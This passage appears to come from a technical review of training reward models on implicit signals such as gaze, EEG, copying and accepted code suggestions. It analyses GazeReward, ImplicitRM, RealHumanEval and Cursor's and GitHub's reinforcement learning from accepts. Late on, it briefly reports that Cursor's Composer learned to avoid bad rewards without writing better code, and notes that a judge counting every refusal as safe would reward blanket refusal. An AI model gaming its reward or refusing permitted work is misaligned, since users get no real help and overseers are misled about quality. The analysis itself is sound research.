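GazeReward, the system that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe in *Seeing Eye to AI*, uses only predicted gaze. It passes the prompt and answer to one of two existing gaze predictors, which stay frozen while the reward model trains. The first estimates only the total reading time of each token and was trained on four collections of recordings from 73 readers in all. The second estimates all five measures and was trained on three collections from 114 readers, some of whom were also among the 73. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list as a limitation that none of these collections was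 designed for their task.

A small neural network, the projector, then turns each token's gaze numbers into a vector of the same length as the reward model's text vectors. The researchers tried two ways of combining the two. GazeConcat puts the sequence of gaze vectors, enclosed by two special markers, before the text. GazeAdd adds each token's gaze vector to its text vector, which requires the token conversion described above. The reward model is an ordinary language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and the researchers trained it on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

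The pairs came from two public datasets with human labels. OASST1 consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and the researchers used the two most different answers to each prompt. In HelpSteer2, they treated the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one. OASST1 provided about 6,600 training pairs and HelpSteer2 about 5,900. The base models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them already aligned. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score. The ranges cover three sets of gaze measures, tested with both methods on Llama and only with GazeConcat on Mistral.

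| Dataset | Base model | Text only (%) | With predicted gaze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 68.9 to 70.2 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 68.3 to 71.5 |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 67.6 to 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7 | 58.5 to 62.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 57.9 to 62.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 56.0 to 58.7 |

All 30 gaze variants beat the text-only model, by 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points, and the paper marks 15 of the differences as statistically significant. The accuracy gains of "over 10%" in the paper's introduction are relative. For example, the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% is a relative gain of 17%.

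The 30 results are not fully independent, because they share six baselines and two small test sets, with 416 pairs from OASST1 and 364 from HelpSteer2. On OASST1, the best variant for each base model ranked about 18 to 25 more pairs correctly than the text-only model. The three training runs that the researchers averaged show how much accuracy varies from run to run, but not how much it would change with other test pairs. With 416 pairs, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

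The gains were also largest where the text-only model had learned least. On HelpSteer2 it was right 53% to 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, the text-only Mistral model scored 41.2% and the best gaze version 60.5%. The paper describes this as a gain of over 40%, but much of it only brought the model up to the 50% that guessing would score.

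It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from gaze. GazeReward adds parameters and a second sequence of inputs, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues don't report a version that gives the projector other numbers in place of the gaze data. Readers look longer at long and rare words, so word lengths and frequencies might produce part of the same improvement. Random numbers would show how much the added parameters and inputs contribute by themselves, and testing both alternatives would take few resources.

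The paper concludes that the two duration measures, total reading time and first fixation duration, matter most, but its tables don't clearly support this. In the ten direct comparisons available for the second predictor, the full set of five measures did better than those two alone six times.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a policy with GazeReward, but they name this as a next step. That test matters because the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, as the IFLLM results showed.

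### Spreading attention over neighbouring words

GazeReward assigns all of the time in a fixation to the word under the eye, but readers also take in some of the text around it. In English, they pick up information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, built this into GazeReward. They take the predicted total reading time of each token and spread it over the neighbouring tokens. The share that goes from token $j$ to token $i$ is proportional to

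$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ has one value for tokens to the left of $j$ and another for $j$ itself and tokens to the right. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total reading time unchanged. The reward model learns both values of $\sigma$ during training. In the configuration with the highest accuracy on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, the next token to the left gets 46% as much weight as the fixated token, and the one before that gets 4%. On the right, the next token gets 96%, and even the fourth gets 51%.

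Lee and colleagues compared this with GazeReward's original method, in which each token keeps its own predicted reading time. The table shows average accuracy over six training runs.

| Dataset | Base model and method | Time on single tokens (%) | Time spread out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.3 | 71.9 |
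| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 65.7 | 74.2 |

Lee and colleagues used predicted gaze in both columns and trained no text-only model, so their experiment measures the effect of spreading the gaze but can't show how much gaze adds to text alone. Comparing their 74.8% with GazeReward's text-only 65.5% would be unreliable, because they excluded long examples and changed other training details.

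Some of the gain on OASST1 comes from avoiding bad runs. With GazeConcat and Llama 3 8B, the original method had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs, and the new one 1.3. Lee and colleagues suggest that a high value on a single token can disrupt training, and that spreading the values makes this less likely.

The human-like shape of the distribution seems to matter less than the smoothing. A symmetric version, which learned a single $\sigma$ for both sides, reached 74.2% on OASST1, close to the asymmetric version's 74.8%. A fixed asymmetric curve, four times as wide on the right as on the left, reached only 71.5%. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left, the opposite of how people read English. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetry alone can't explain the gain. They suspect that HelpSteer2 gave a weaker training signal because it has only two answers per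 prompt, so they couldn't choose pairs that differed strongly.

The largest gain, 8.5 points, came on UltraFeedback. Language models supplied its preference labels, so the gain can't come from recovering how human readers reacted. It is consistent with predicted gaze serving as a useful description of the text. Researchers could test whether gaze is needed even for that by smoothing another property of the tokens, such as their rarity, in the same way.

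### Gaze as a weight on tokens

Gaze can also determine how much each token counts in training, without being an input to the reward model. In RLHF, the reward model usually gives one score for a complete answer, and the policy has to learn from it which of several hundred tokens contributed to that score. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) tested both a gaze-aware reward model and a method that uses gaze to distribute the score over the tokens. In the simplest version of this method, if a three-token answer scored 2.0 and its tokens took 50%, 30% and 20% of the reading time, they would receive 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4.

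Galliamov and colleagues report that training with predicted gaze converged faster, with equal or slightly better final performance. This benefit is plausible because predicted gaze may direct training towards the relevant words sooner, even though it contains no new evidence about which answer is better. Its practical value depends on whether it saves more computing time in training than the gaze predictor uses.

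EyeMulator, the work on code models by Zhang and colleagues that Chang and colleagues cite, applies weights in SFT. Ordinary SFT adds up the losses of all the tokens in an example answer. A weighted version minimises

$$-\sum_t w_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x$ is the prompt, and $w_t$ is larger for tokens that attract more attention. If programmers look at a function's name for three times as long as at a bracket, a mistake on the name could cost three times as much. The examples remain the same, and so does the assumption that they are all worth imitating. Gaze used in this way helps to show which parts of a program matter to a reader, but not whether the reader approved of it.

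Weights, like inputs, can be recorded or predicted. They are recorded if someone read that exact example in front of an eye tracker, and predicted if they came from a model or from an average for that type of word.

### Recorded gaze on chatbot answers and images

OASST-ETC is the dataset closest to what a gaze-based reward model would need. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025, *OASST-ETC Dataset*) recorded it at Telefónica's research laboratory in Barcelona. They selected 360 English prompts from OASST1, each with its two most contrasting answers. Participants read the two answers one after the other on a 27-inch monitor, rated each one and then chose between them. The researchers recorded participants' gaze and electrodermal activity (changes in how well the skin conducts electricity). They excluded two of the 26 participants for poor data, and the remaining 24 all had at least a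 master's degree from a programme taught in English.

Three people shared each group of 45 prompts. Each judged 30 and could skip the ones they didn't know enough about. This produced about 720 choices, similar to IFLLM's 695 pairs, but the gaze data was much more precise. People's reading patterns differed between the answers they preferred and those they rejected. The researchers also compared human reading with the attention of language models, which is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes text. The two correlated more strongly for preferred answers.

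Both findings are differences between group averages, so they don't show how well gaze would predict a single choice. When several participants had read the same answer, the researchers averaged their measurements to reduce individual differences. Averaging gives a more stable measure of how people read the text, but it removes some of the information that only recorded gaze can provide.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also generated predicted gaze for comparison, so OASST-ETC would allow a direct test of what recorded gaze adds. One reward model would use the text alone, a second would add predicted gaze, and a third would instead add each reader's own gaze. If the second outperformed the first, that would show that a summary of typical reading helps. If the third outperformed the second, that would show that individual readers' gaze contains information the text doesn't. Because the dataset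 has only 24 readers, the models should be tested on readers whose data was left out of training.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their predictions on people left out of the training data, although with images instead of text. Thirty participants each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images next to the prompt, chose one image from each pair and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A logistic regression on 23 gaze measures predicted the choices with 75.1% accuracy, in cross-validation that kept all of a participant's trials in the same fold.

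Most of that accuracy came from the last place the participant looked, which alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. In the final second before the key press, gaze shifted from an even split to about 80% on the image the person was about to choose, a well-known effect in decision research. This shift has little value for training because the key press provides the label moments later anyway. A chatbot user who reads a single answer doesn't make such a choice.

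Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 67.6% (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 74.0%). People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13. The difference was very consistent across participants but small compared with the variation between trials, so gaze predicted individual choices only moderately well. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to train reward models on gaze without explicit labels.

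Papadopoulos and colleagues see more promise in using gaze to estimate how sure people are. The number of times a participant looked from one image to the other distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66.1% accuracy. Always guessing the more common category would have reached 55.0%, and response time alone reached 58.1%. Unsure participants also switched more often per second (0.38 times, against 0.31 for confident ones), so the difference isn't only due to their taking longer. A developer could use gaze to improve explicit labels rather than replace them, by giving hesitant choices less weight in the reward model's loss or sending them to a second annotator. The researchers propose this but didn't train a reward model or compare gaze with the cheaper option of using the participants' own confidence ratings.

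### Recorded gaze in DPO

Two studies used eye-tracking data to train a policy, both on narrow tasks. Kiegeland et al. (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used it to build preference data for DPO, to make a language model write text with a chosen sentiment. They conclude that eye tracking can be a valuable signal for tuning. Despite the title, their abstract refers to eye tracking in general and doesn't mention pupil size. Lee and colleagues describe the data as human, which would place the study among those that used recorded data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues object in the GazeReward paper that the approach suits only one task and dataset, and that ranking texts by gaze uses only part of the information in it.

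Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, kept explicit labels and used gaze to adjust the training. Their material was 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They had recordings from 38 people, each of whom had read one sentence from every pair. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO to prefer the grammatical sentence, with an extra term in the loss:

$$\ell = \cos(h_1, h_0) \cdot \lVert g_1 - g_0 \rVert$$

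Here $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the model's internal vectors for the two sentences. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors $g_1$ and $g_0$ contain gaze measures for the same sentences, such as the number of regressions or the total fixation time. Training can change only the first factor, because the gaze difference is fixed. That difference determines how strongly the loss pushes the two internal vectors apart, so a mistake that strongly disrupted reading has more effect on the model than one that people hardly noticed.

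Once trained, the model does not need gaze data. Bondar and colleagues tested it on the text of new sentences, some similar to the training material and some different from it. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

| Training | Similar sentences | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Mistral model) | 0.473 | 0.428 |
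| DPO, text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the extra term but no gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| DPO with recorded gaze, separate readers | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| DPO with recorded gaze, averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| DPO with recorded fixation and saccade counts, averaged | 0.472 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus predicted gaze for 30 more pairs | 0.471 | 0.446 |

Recorded gaze from separate readers gave the best result. The third row is a control, which shows that pushing the vectors apart without gaze accounts for only part of the improvement. The control is incomplete because, if the typical gaze difference was larger than 1, the gaze version also pushed harder on average. Shuffling the gaze differences between sentence pairs would keep the average strength the same and remove only the link between a sentence and its readers.

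The number of training examples may matter too. For each sentence pair, Bondar and colleagues drew 20 random combinations of readers and treated each as a separate example, turning 153 pairs into 3,060 examples. Most of the advantage disappeared in the averaged version, which has one gaze vector per sentence. This could mean that differences between readers are informative, but it could also reflect the loss of the repeated examples. Nobody read both sentences of a pair, so every gaze difference in the unaveraged version mixes the effect of the grammar with differences between two people.

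Predicted gaze added almost nothing (last two rows). This comparison is weak because the researchers generated predicted gaze for only 30 pairs and their predictor couldn't estimate durations. In the recorded data, durations and counts together worked better than counts alone. The task is also very different from judging chatbot answers, since the labels mark whether a sentence is grammatical, not which sentence a reader prefers.

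### Brain signals as an alternative

The nearest alternative to gaze is an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews. An eye tracker ran at the same time, so the researchers could match brain activity to the word each person was looking at. They represented each word with 840 EEG values and joined these to the text in much the same way as GazeConcat. A model based on Llama 3 8B then chose the more positive of two reviews. It was right 79.3% of the time with the text alone, 82.9% with text and EEG, and 75.4% when random numbers replaced the EEG.

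The EEG was recorded from the readers, so it could contain information about them, and the random numbers are a kind of control that GazeReward lacks. But the random numbers made the model worse than having no extra input, so they were an easy control to beat. Real EEG from a different sentence would be a harder control. The labels came from the reviews' known sentiment, so the model learned to recognise a positive review rather than detect whether the reader liked it.

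Harada and Oseki then used the predicted labels to train GPT-2 Large with DPO to write positive reviews. On the 506 pairs that also had human ratings, the EEG-based labels did about as well as the human ones or slightly better. Labels from the text-only model did similarly well, so the experiment gives little evidence that the brain recordings improved the final policy.

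## What does it mean when a user copies or accepts an answer?

Copying an answer or accepting a code suggestion is far easier to record than gaze, and it is usually reasonable to treat either as approval. Answers that nobody copied are harder to interpret.

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on copies and similar actions, to address two problems. A satisfied user may leave without copying anything, and people rarely copy some kinds of answer, however good. They paste facts into documents, but have little reason to copy a friendly reply in casual conversation. A developer who reads every missing copy as dislike would underrate good answers, especially conversational ones.

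Statisticians call such data positive-unlabelled, meaning that some good cases are marked and all other cases, good or bad, are not. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of web bookmarks. Users like the pages they bookmark, but the pages they haven't bookmarked include both liked and disliked ones. The simplest approach, usually called naive training, treats every unmarked case as bad. It underestimates how many cases are good, and the error grows as the share of good cases that are marked shrinks.

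### Preference and propensity

ImplicitRM treats a copy as the joint result of two facts about the user that nobody observes:

$$C = L \times A$$

Let $C$ be 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 if not. Let $L$ be 1 if they liked it, and let $A$ be 1 if they would copy this kind of answer if they liked it. The user likes the answer with probability $p$, and $A$ is 1 with probability $e$, called the action propensity. Wang and colleagues assume that $L$ and $A$ are independent given the prompt and the answer, so the probability of a copy is $p \times e$.

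The two hidden facts divide users into four groups. The table gives the probability of each group for an answer that 60% of users like, at propensities of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Did the user like it? | Disposed to copy? | Copied? | Probability if $e = 0.2$ | Probability if $e = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| No | No | No | 0.32 | 0.08 |

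A copy places the user in the top row with certainty. Without a copy, the user could be in any of the other three, and the probability that they liked the answer is

$$q = \frac{p(1-e)}{1-pe}$$

If the propensity to copy a liked answer is 0.2, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55, only slightly below the initial estimate of 0.6. If the propensity is 0.8, the probability is 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23, so the user probably didn't like the answer.

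ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as training targets. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. Two small neural networks then read the same embedding. One estimates $p$ and becomes the reward model, and the other estimates $e$. At each step, the method uses their current estimates to calculate $q$ for the uncopied answers. It then adjusts the preference network to reduce

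$$-\left[t \log \hat{p} + (1-t)\log(1-\hat{p})\right]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the network's estimate. The target $t$ is 1 for a copied answer and $q$ for an uncopied one. An uncopied answer with $q = 0.55$ thus counts as slightly more good than bad, whereas naive training would give it a target of 0.

The propensity network has a loss of the same form. Its target is 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied answer, the target is the probability that the user would have copied it if they had liked it, which is 0.08/0.88, or about 0.09, in the first example. The method then recalculates the targets with the improved estimates and repeats.

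### Why copies alone cannot separate the two

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities depend on $p$ and $e$, which training is supposed to find. The theorem therefore shows that correct estimates would stay correct, but it does not show whether training would reach them.

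The copy rate for an answer is the product of preference, the share of users who like it, and propensity, the chance that a user who likes it copies it. The rate is 12% if 60% of users like the answer and the propensity is 0.2, but also if 20% like it and the propensity is 0.6. A developer cannot distinguish these cases using copy data for that answer alone, however much they collect.

ImplicitRM's updates also can't separate preference from propensity. Suppose users copy an answer 12% of the time and the current estimates are 0.6 for preference and 0.2 for propensity. The preference target is 1 for a copied answer and 0.545 for an uncopied one, so the average target is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.545 = 0.6, and the estimate doesn't change. If the estimates are swapped, the target for an uncopied answer is 0.08/0.88, the average is 0.2, and the preference estimate again doesn't change. The same is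 true of every pair of estimates whose product is 0.12, so the result depends on the starting values. If both start at 0.5, for example, repeated updates bring both to about 0.35, the square root of 0.12.

This is a known problem with positive-unlabelled data. When the propensity (the probability that a positive case gets labelled) can vary, Furmańczyk and colleagues call it "clearly impossible in general" to identify both the propensity and the probability that a case is positive. Multiplying one estimate by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the fit unchanged, and so does swapping the two. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) describes the ambiguity in medical records, where a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may not have received one yet.

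A real network has to fit many answers with one set of weights, which rules out some combinations. Whether this rules out enough of them depends on further assumptions, and researchers have proposed several.

The most common assumption is that the propensity is the same for every good case. This is called *selected completely at random*, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines it as $e(x) = c$, where $x$ is the observed features of a case and $c$ is a constant. If people copy 20% of the answers they like, whatever the kind, then an answer with a 12% chance of being copied has a 60% chance of being liked. The developer still has to find out the 20%, and Wang and colleagues argue convincingly that no single figure fits both factual questions and small talk. The weaker assumption, *selected at random*, lets the propensity vary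 with the observed features, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity on its own.

Another option is to assume a mathematical form for preference and propensity. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if both follow logistic functions with different coefficients, copy rates determine the two functions but not which is which. To tell them apart, they also assume that the preference coefficients are larger in total than the propensity coefficients. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) uses the same pair of logistic functions and identifies the assumption's specific form as its limitation. ImplicitRM's networks have two hidden layers each and are much more flexible than a logistic function, so this proof doesn't cover them.

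A developer could also assume that the propensity, the chance that a user copies a good answer, depends on only some of the features, as *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) does. The paper also relies on *local certainty*, the idea that some cases in the data are sure to be good. If nearly everyone likes a certain kind of answer, the rate at which people copy it directly estimates its propensity. It is enough to have such cases for every combination of the features that affect propensity. For example, if propensity depended only on whether a chat was factual or small talk, the developer would need to find some answers of each kind that please almost everybody.

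Weng and Engelhard's simulations of 4,000 patients show how much the restriction can matter. Each patient had four features. Two determined who had the condition, and the other two determined how quickly a patient with it would be diagnosed. When both models could use all four features, the method failed completely. When the propensity model could use only the two features that affected diagnosis, the results came close to those of a classifier trained on the true labels. Applying this restriction requires knowing in advance which features matter for which model.

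For chatbots, a natural version of the assumption would be that the propensity depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Two answers to the same prompt would then share one propensity, which cancels when a developer compares their copy rates. If users copy one answer 12% of the time and another 6% of the time, they like the first twice as often, whether the propensity is 0.2 or 0.6. This comparison would be enough for preference pairs. The assumption fails when the form of an answer affects copying. For example, a block of code with a copy button will get more copies than an equally good explanation in prose.

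ImplicitRM includes none of these restrictions. Its two networks have the same design and take the same embedding as input, so it resembles the version that failed in Weng and Engelhard's simulation. The two losses are also symmetric, so they don't determine which network should learn preference. A straightforward way to settle the question would be to ask a random sample of users for explicit ratings, but this would bring back some of the labels that the method is meant to replace.

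### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in these experiments from explicit labels in three public datasets. They used the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer, which has about 37,000 prompts with answers, and the overall scores that GPT-4 had assigned in UltraFeedback. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they used the severity of the harm that an answer could cause. They split each scale at its median to class every answer as liked or disliked, then marked some of the liked ones as copied. The test data kept the original labels.

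The table shows how well each reward model's predictions matched those labels, measured by $R^2$. The middle column gives the best result for each dataset among the 14 other methods compared, not counting naive training.

| Dataset | Naive training | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

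ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets. It beat naive training by a wide margin but the strongest alternative by only 0.03 to 0.05, and the paper's table has no standard errors. Another method, SelectMix, had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The default embeddings came from an existing reward model, which could already have learned much about preferences from explicit labels. That can't fully explain ImplicitRM's lead over naive training, because it also beat naive training on PKU-SafeRLHF with embeddings from five ordinary Qwen3 and Llama 2 models.

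The larger problem is that the simulation left out one of the two difficulties. It included users who liked an answer without copying it, but no equivalent of small talk, which people don't copy however good it is. In the first step, a user acted with probability 1 if they liked the answer and 0.5 if they disliked it, though the 0.5 made no difference because a disliked answer never counted as copied. The researchers then hid or revealed copies at random until a set share of the liked answers counted as copied, so every liked answer had the same chance of being copied, whatever kind it was.

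A constant propensity also makes naive training look worse than it is. If users copy half of the answers they like, a well-fitted naive model assigns 0.45 to an answer that 90% of users like and 0.10 to one that 20% like. These scores rank the answers correctly but are half as large as they should be. $R^2$ penalises this error, although a policy learns from the differences between rewards. None of the three measures in the paper tests whether the reward models rank answers correctly.

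Wang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the method. One ruled out users who liked an answer but weren't disposed to copy it, and the other froze the propensity network. Both had a lower $R^2$ than the full method, and the researchers conclude from the second result that propensities differ between answers. But their simulation used the same propensity for all liked answers. Freezing an untrained network probably fixed the propensity at the wrong level, which would lower $R^2$ by itself.

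The other reduced version removes that group, so every uncopied answer has a preference target of 0 and every copied answer a target of 1. This is exactly the naive loss, so the two should have performed alike, but on UltraFeedback the reduced version scored 0.45 and naive training 0.15. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which reduced version is which, but whichever is correct, the version with the naive loss achieves between 40% and 80% of ImplicitRM's gain over naive training. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage must therefore come from another difference, perhaps in the learning rate or in when training stopped.

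In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train policies for 20 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged the policies' answers to three collections of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage it classified as safe.

| Policy | Benchmark | Naive training | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
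|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 83.8 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | StrongReject | 90.1 | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WildGuardMix | 76.5 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | HarmBench | 90.8 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | StrongReject | 92.2 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | WildGuardMix | 80.9 | 87.0 | 89.7 |

ImplicitRM came first in all six comparisons, which suggests that its reward model was better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Correcting the scale can't explain the gain, because standard GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which cancels any constant factor. The researchers told the judge to count any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%. They didn't measure whether the policies still answered harmless questions.

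Safety is also a strange test for a method based on copying, because the simulation assumes that users copy the harmless answer. A real user who asked for help with malware would be more likely to copy the code and ignore a refusal. A reward model trained on those copies could learn to favour harmful answers, and correcting for propensity would not help, because the user does prefer the harmful answer.

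### Do programmers copy the code that helps them?

Code assistants offer better evidence, because researchers can compare what programmers copied or accepted with how well they did their work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, work on short coding tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no assistant, some had a chat window, and some had autocomplete, which showed greyed-out code at the cursor that they could accept with the Tab key. Those with an assistant each used only one model. Participants accepted 11.3% of 5,204 autocomplete suggestions and copied code from 35.8% of 1,055 chat messages.

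The table compares the three models that appeared in both forms. Participants without an assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

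Acceptance and copying rank the models in the same order as the helpfulness ratings, with CodeLlama 34B last. Yet people who used CodeLlama 34B finished tasks faster than people who used the smaller CodeLlama, by an average of 22.8% in the chat version (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). A developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance or copying would have picked the model whose users took longer.

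Participants' comments suggest why. Over half of those who suggested improvements to the 34B autocomplete system complained that it missed the context, for example by offering code in the wrong programming language. The 34B chat model took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and delay can reduce copying without making the answer itself any worse.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, which is a strong claim for a comparison of so few models. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. CodeLlama 34B had a lower acceptance rate than the 7B model, but the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.19$), and none of the differences in copying were statistically significant. The study does show that a clear gain in speed doesn't always show up in acceptance and copy rates. But it compares whole models,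 so it can't show whether the answers people copied were more useful than the ones they left.

Acceptance can also mislead about a single suggestion. Programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with proper formatting and then delete it, and they sometimes reject one by accident. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code remained unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B survived more often than code from CodeLlama 7B, so survival fits the time measurements better than acceptance does.

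The study also provides evidence that acceptance depends on the situation. Participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had pressed a key to request it than if it had appeared automatically. Propensity may explain part of this difference, since someone who has just asked for code is ready to use it. But people may also ask when a good suggestion is easier to produce. The acceptance data can't separate these explanations, for the same reason that ImplicitRM can't separate preference from propensity.

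### Training on accepted suggestions

Companies that make code editors have begun to train models directly on whether users accept a suggestion. The accounts below come from the companies themselves, and independent researchers haven't confirmed the results.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, puts its volume at over 400 million requests a day. The post explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $a$, the expected reward for showing it is

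$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's length.

An older solution was to filter the model's output without changing the model. According to the same post, an outside programmer found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

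Cursor did this with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The method's calculations are valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so each update needs fresh reactions from users. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect the reactions for the next training step. IFLLM's reward model would have needed this arrangement.

Cursor claims that its new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. The new one would show 790, and they would accept about 303. Programmers would benefit from fewer interruptions, with 487 unwanted suggestions instead of 700, but the figures don't show that the accepted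 code got any better.

A reward of −0.25 for every suggestion that isn't accepted treats them all as failures, as naive training does with uncopied answers. The mistake is less serious here because a suggestion appears where the programmer is typing, so typing something else is a fairly clear sign that it wasn't useful at that moment. The developer is also deciding whether to interrupt someone, and the probability of acceptance, which combines preference and propensity, is close to what they need for that decision. The exact rule for recording a rejection still matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to build a similar system with open-source software, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. That rule would count a programmer who spent 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it as having rejected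 it.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. They don't give the formula for the rewards. In an A/B test, which shows different versions to different users at the same time, the new version's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and its users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement, given how participants in the RealHumanEval study reacted to a slow model. Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without writing better code.

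According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025), the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Finishing a variable name, for instance, is easy to get right but saves the programmer very little. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. It claims that a new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

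That model did learn by reinforcement, but GitHub describes the reward in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't mention users' acceptances. For a related feature that suggests the next edit, the reward came from a large reasoning model that graded the suggestions. GitHub chose this method partly because it could then train on code samples without a known correct edit. It used acceptances later, when it tested candidate models on a small share of real requests and decided which to release. The table shows the reported change for each 2025 release compared with the model it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate the total number of accepted suggestions.

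| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Total accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
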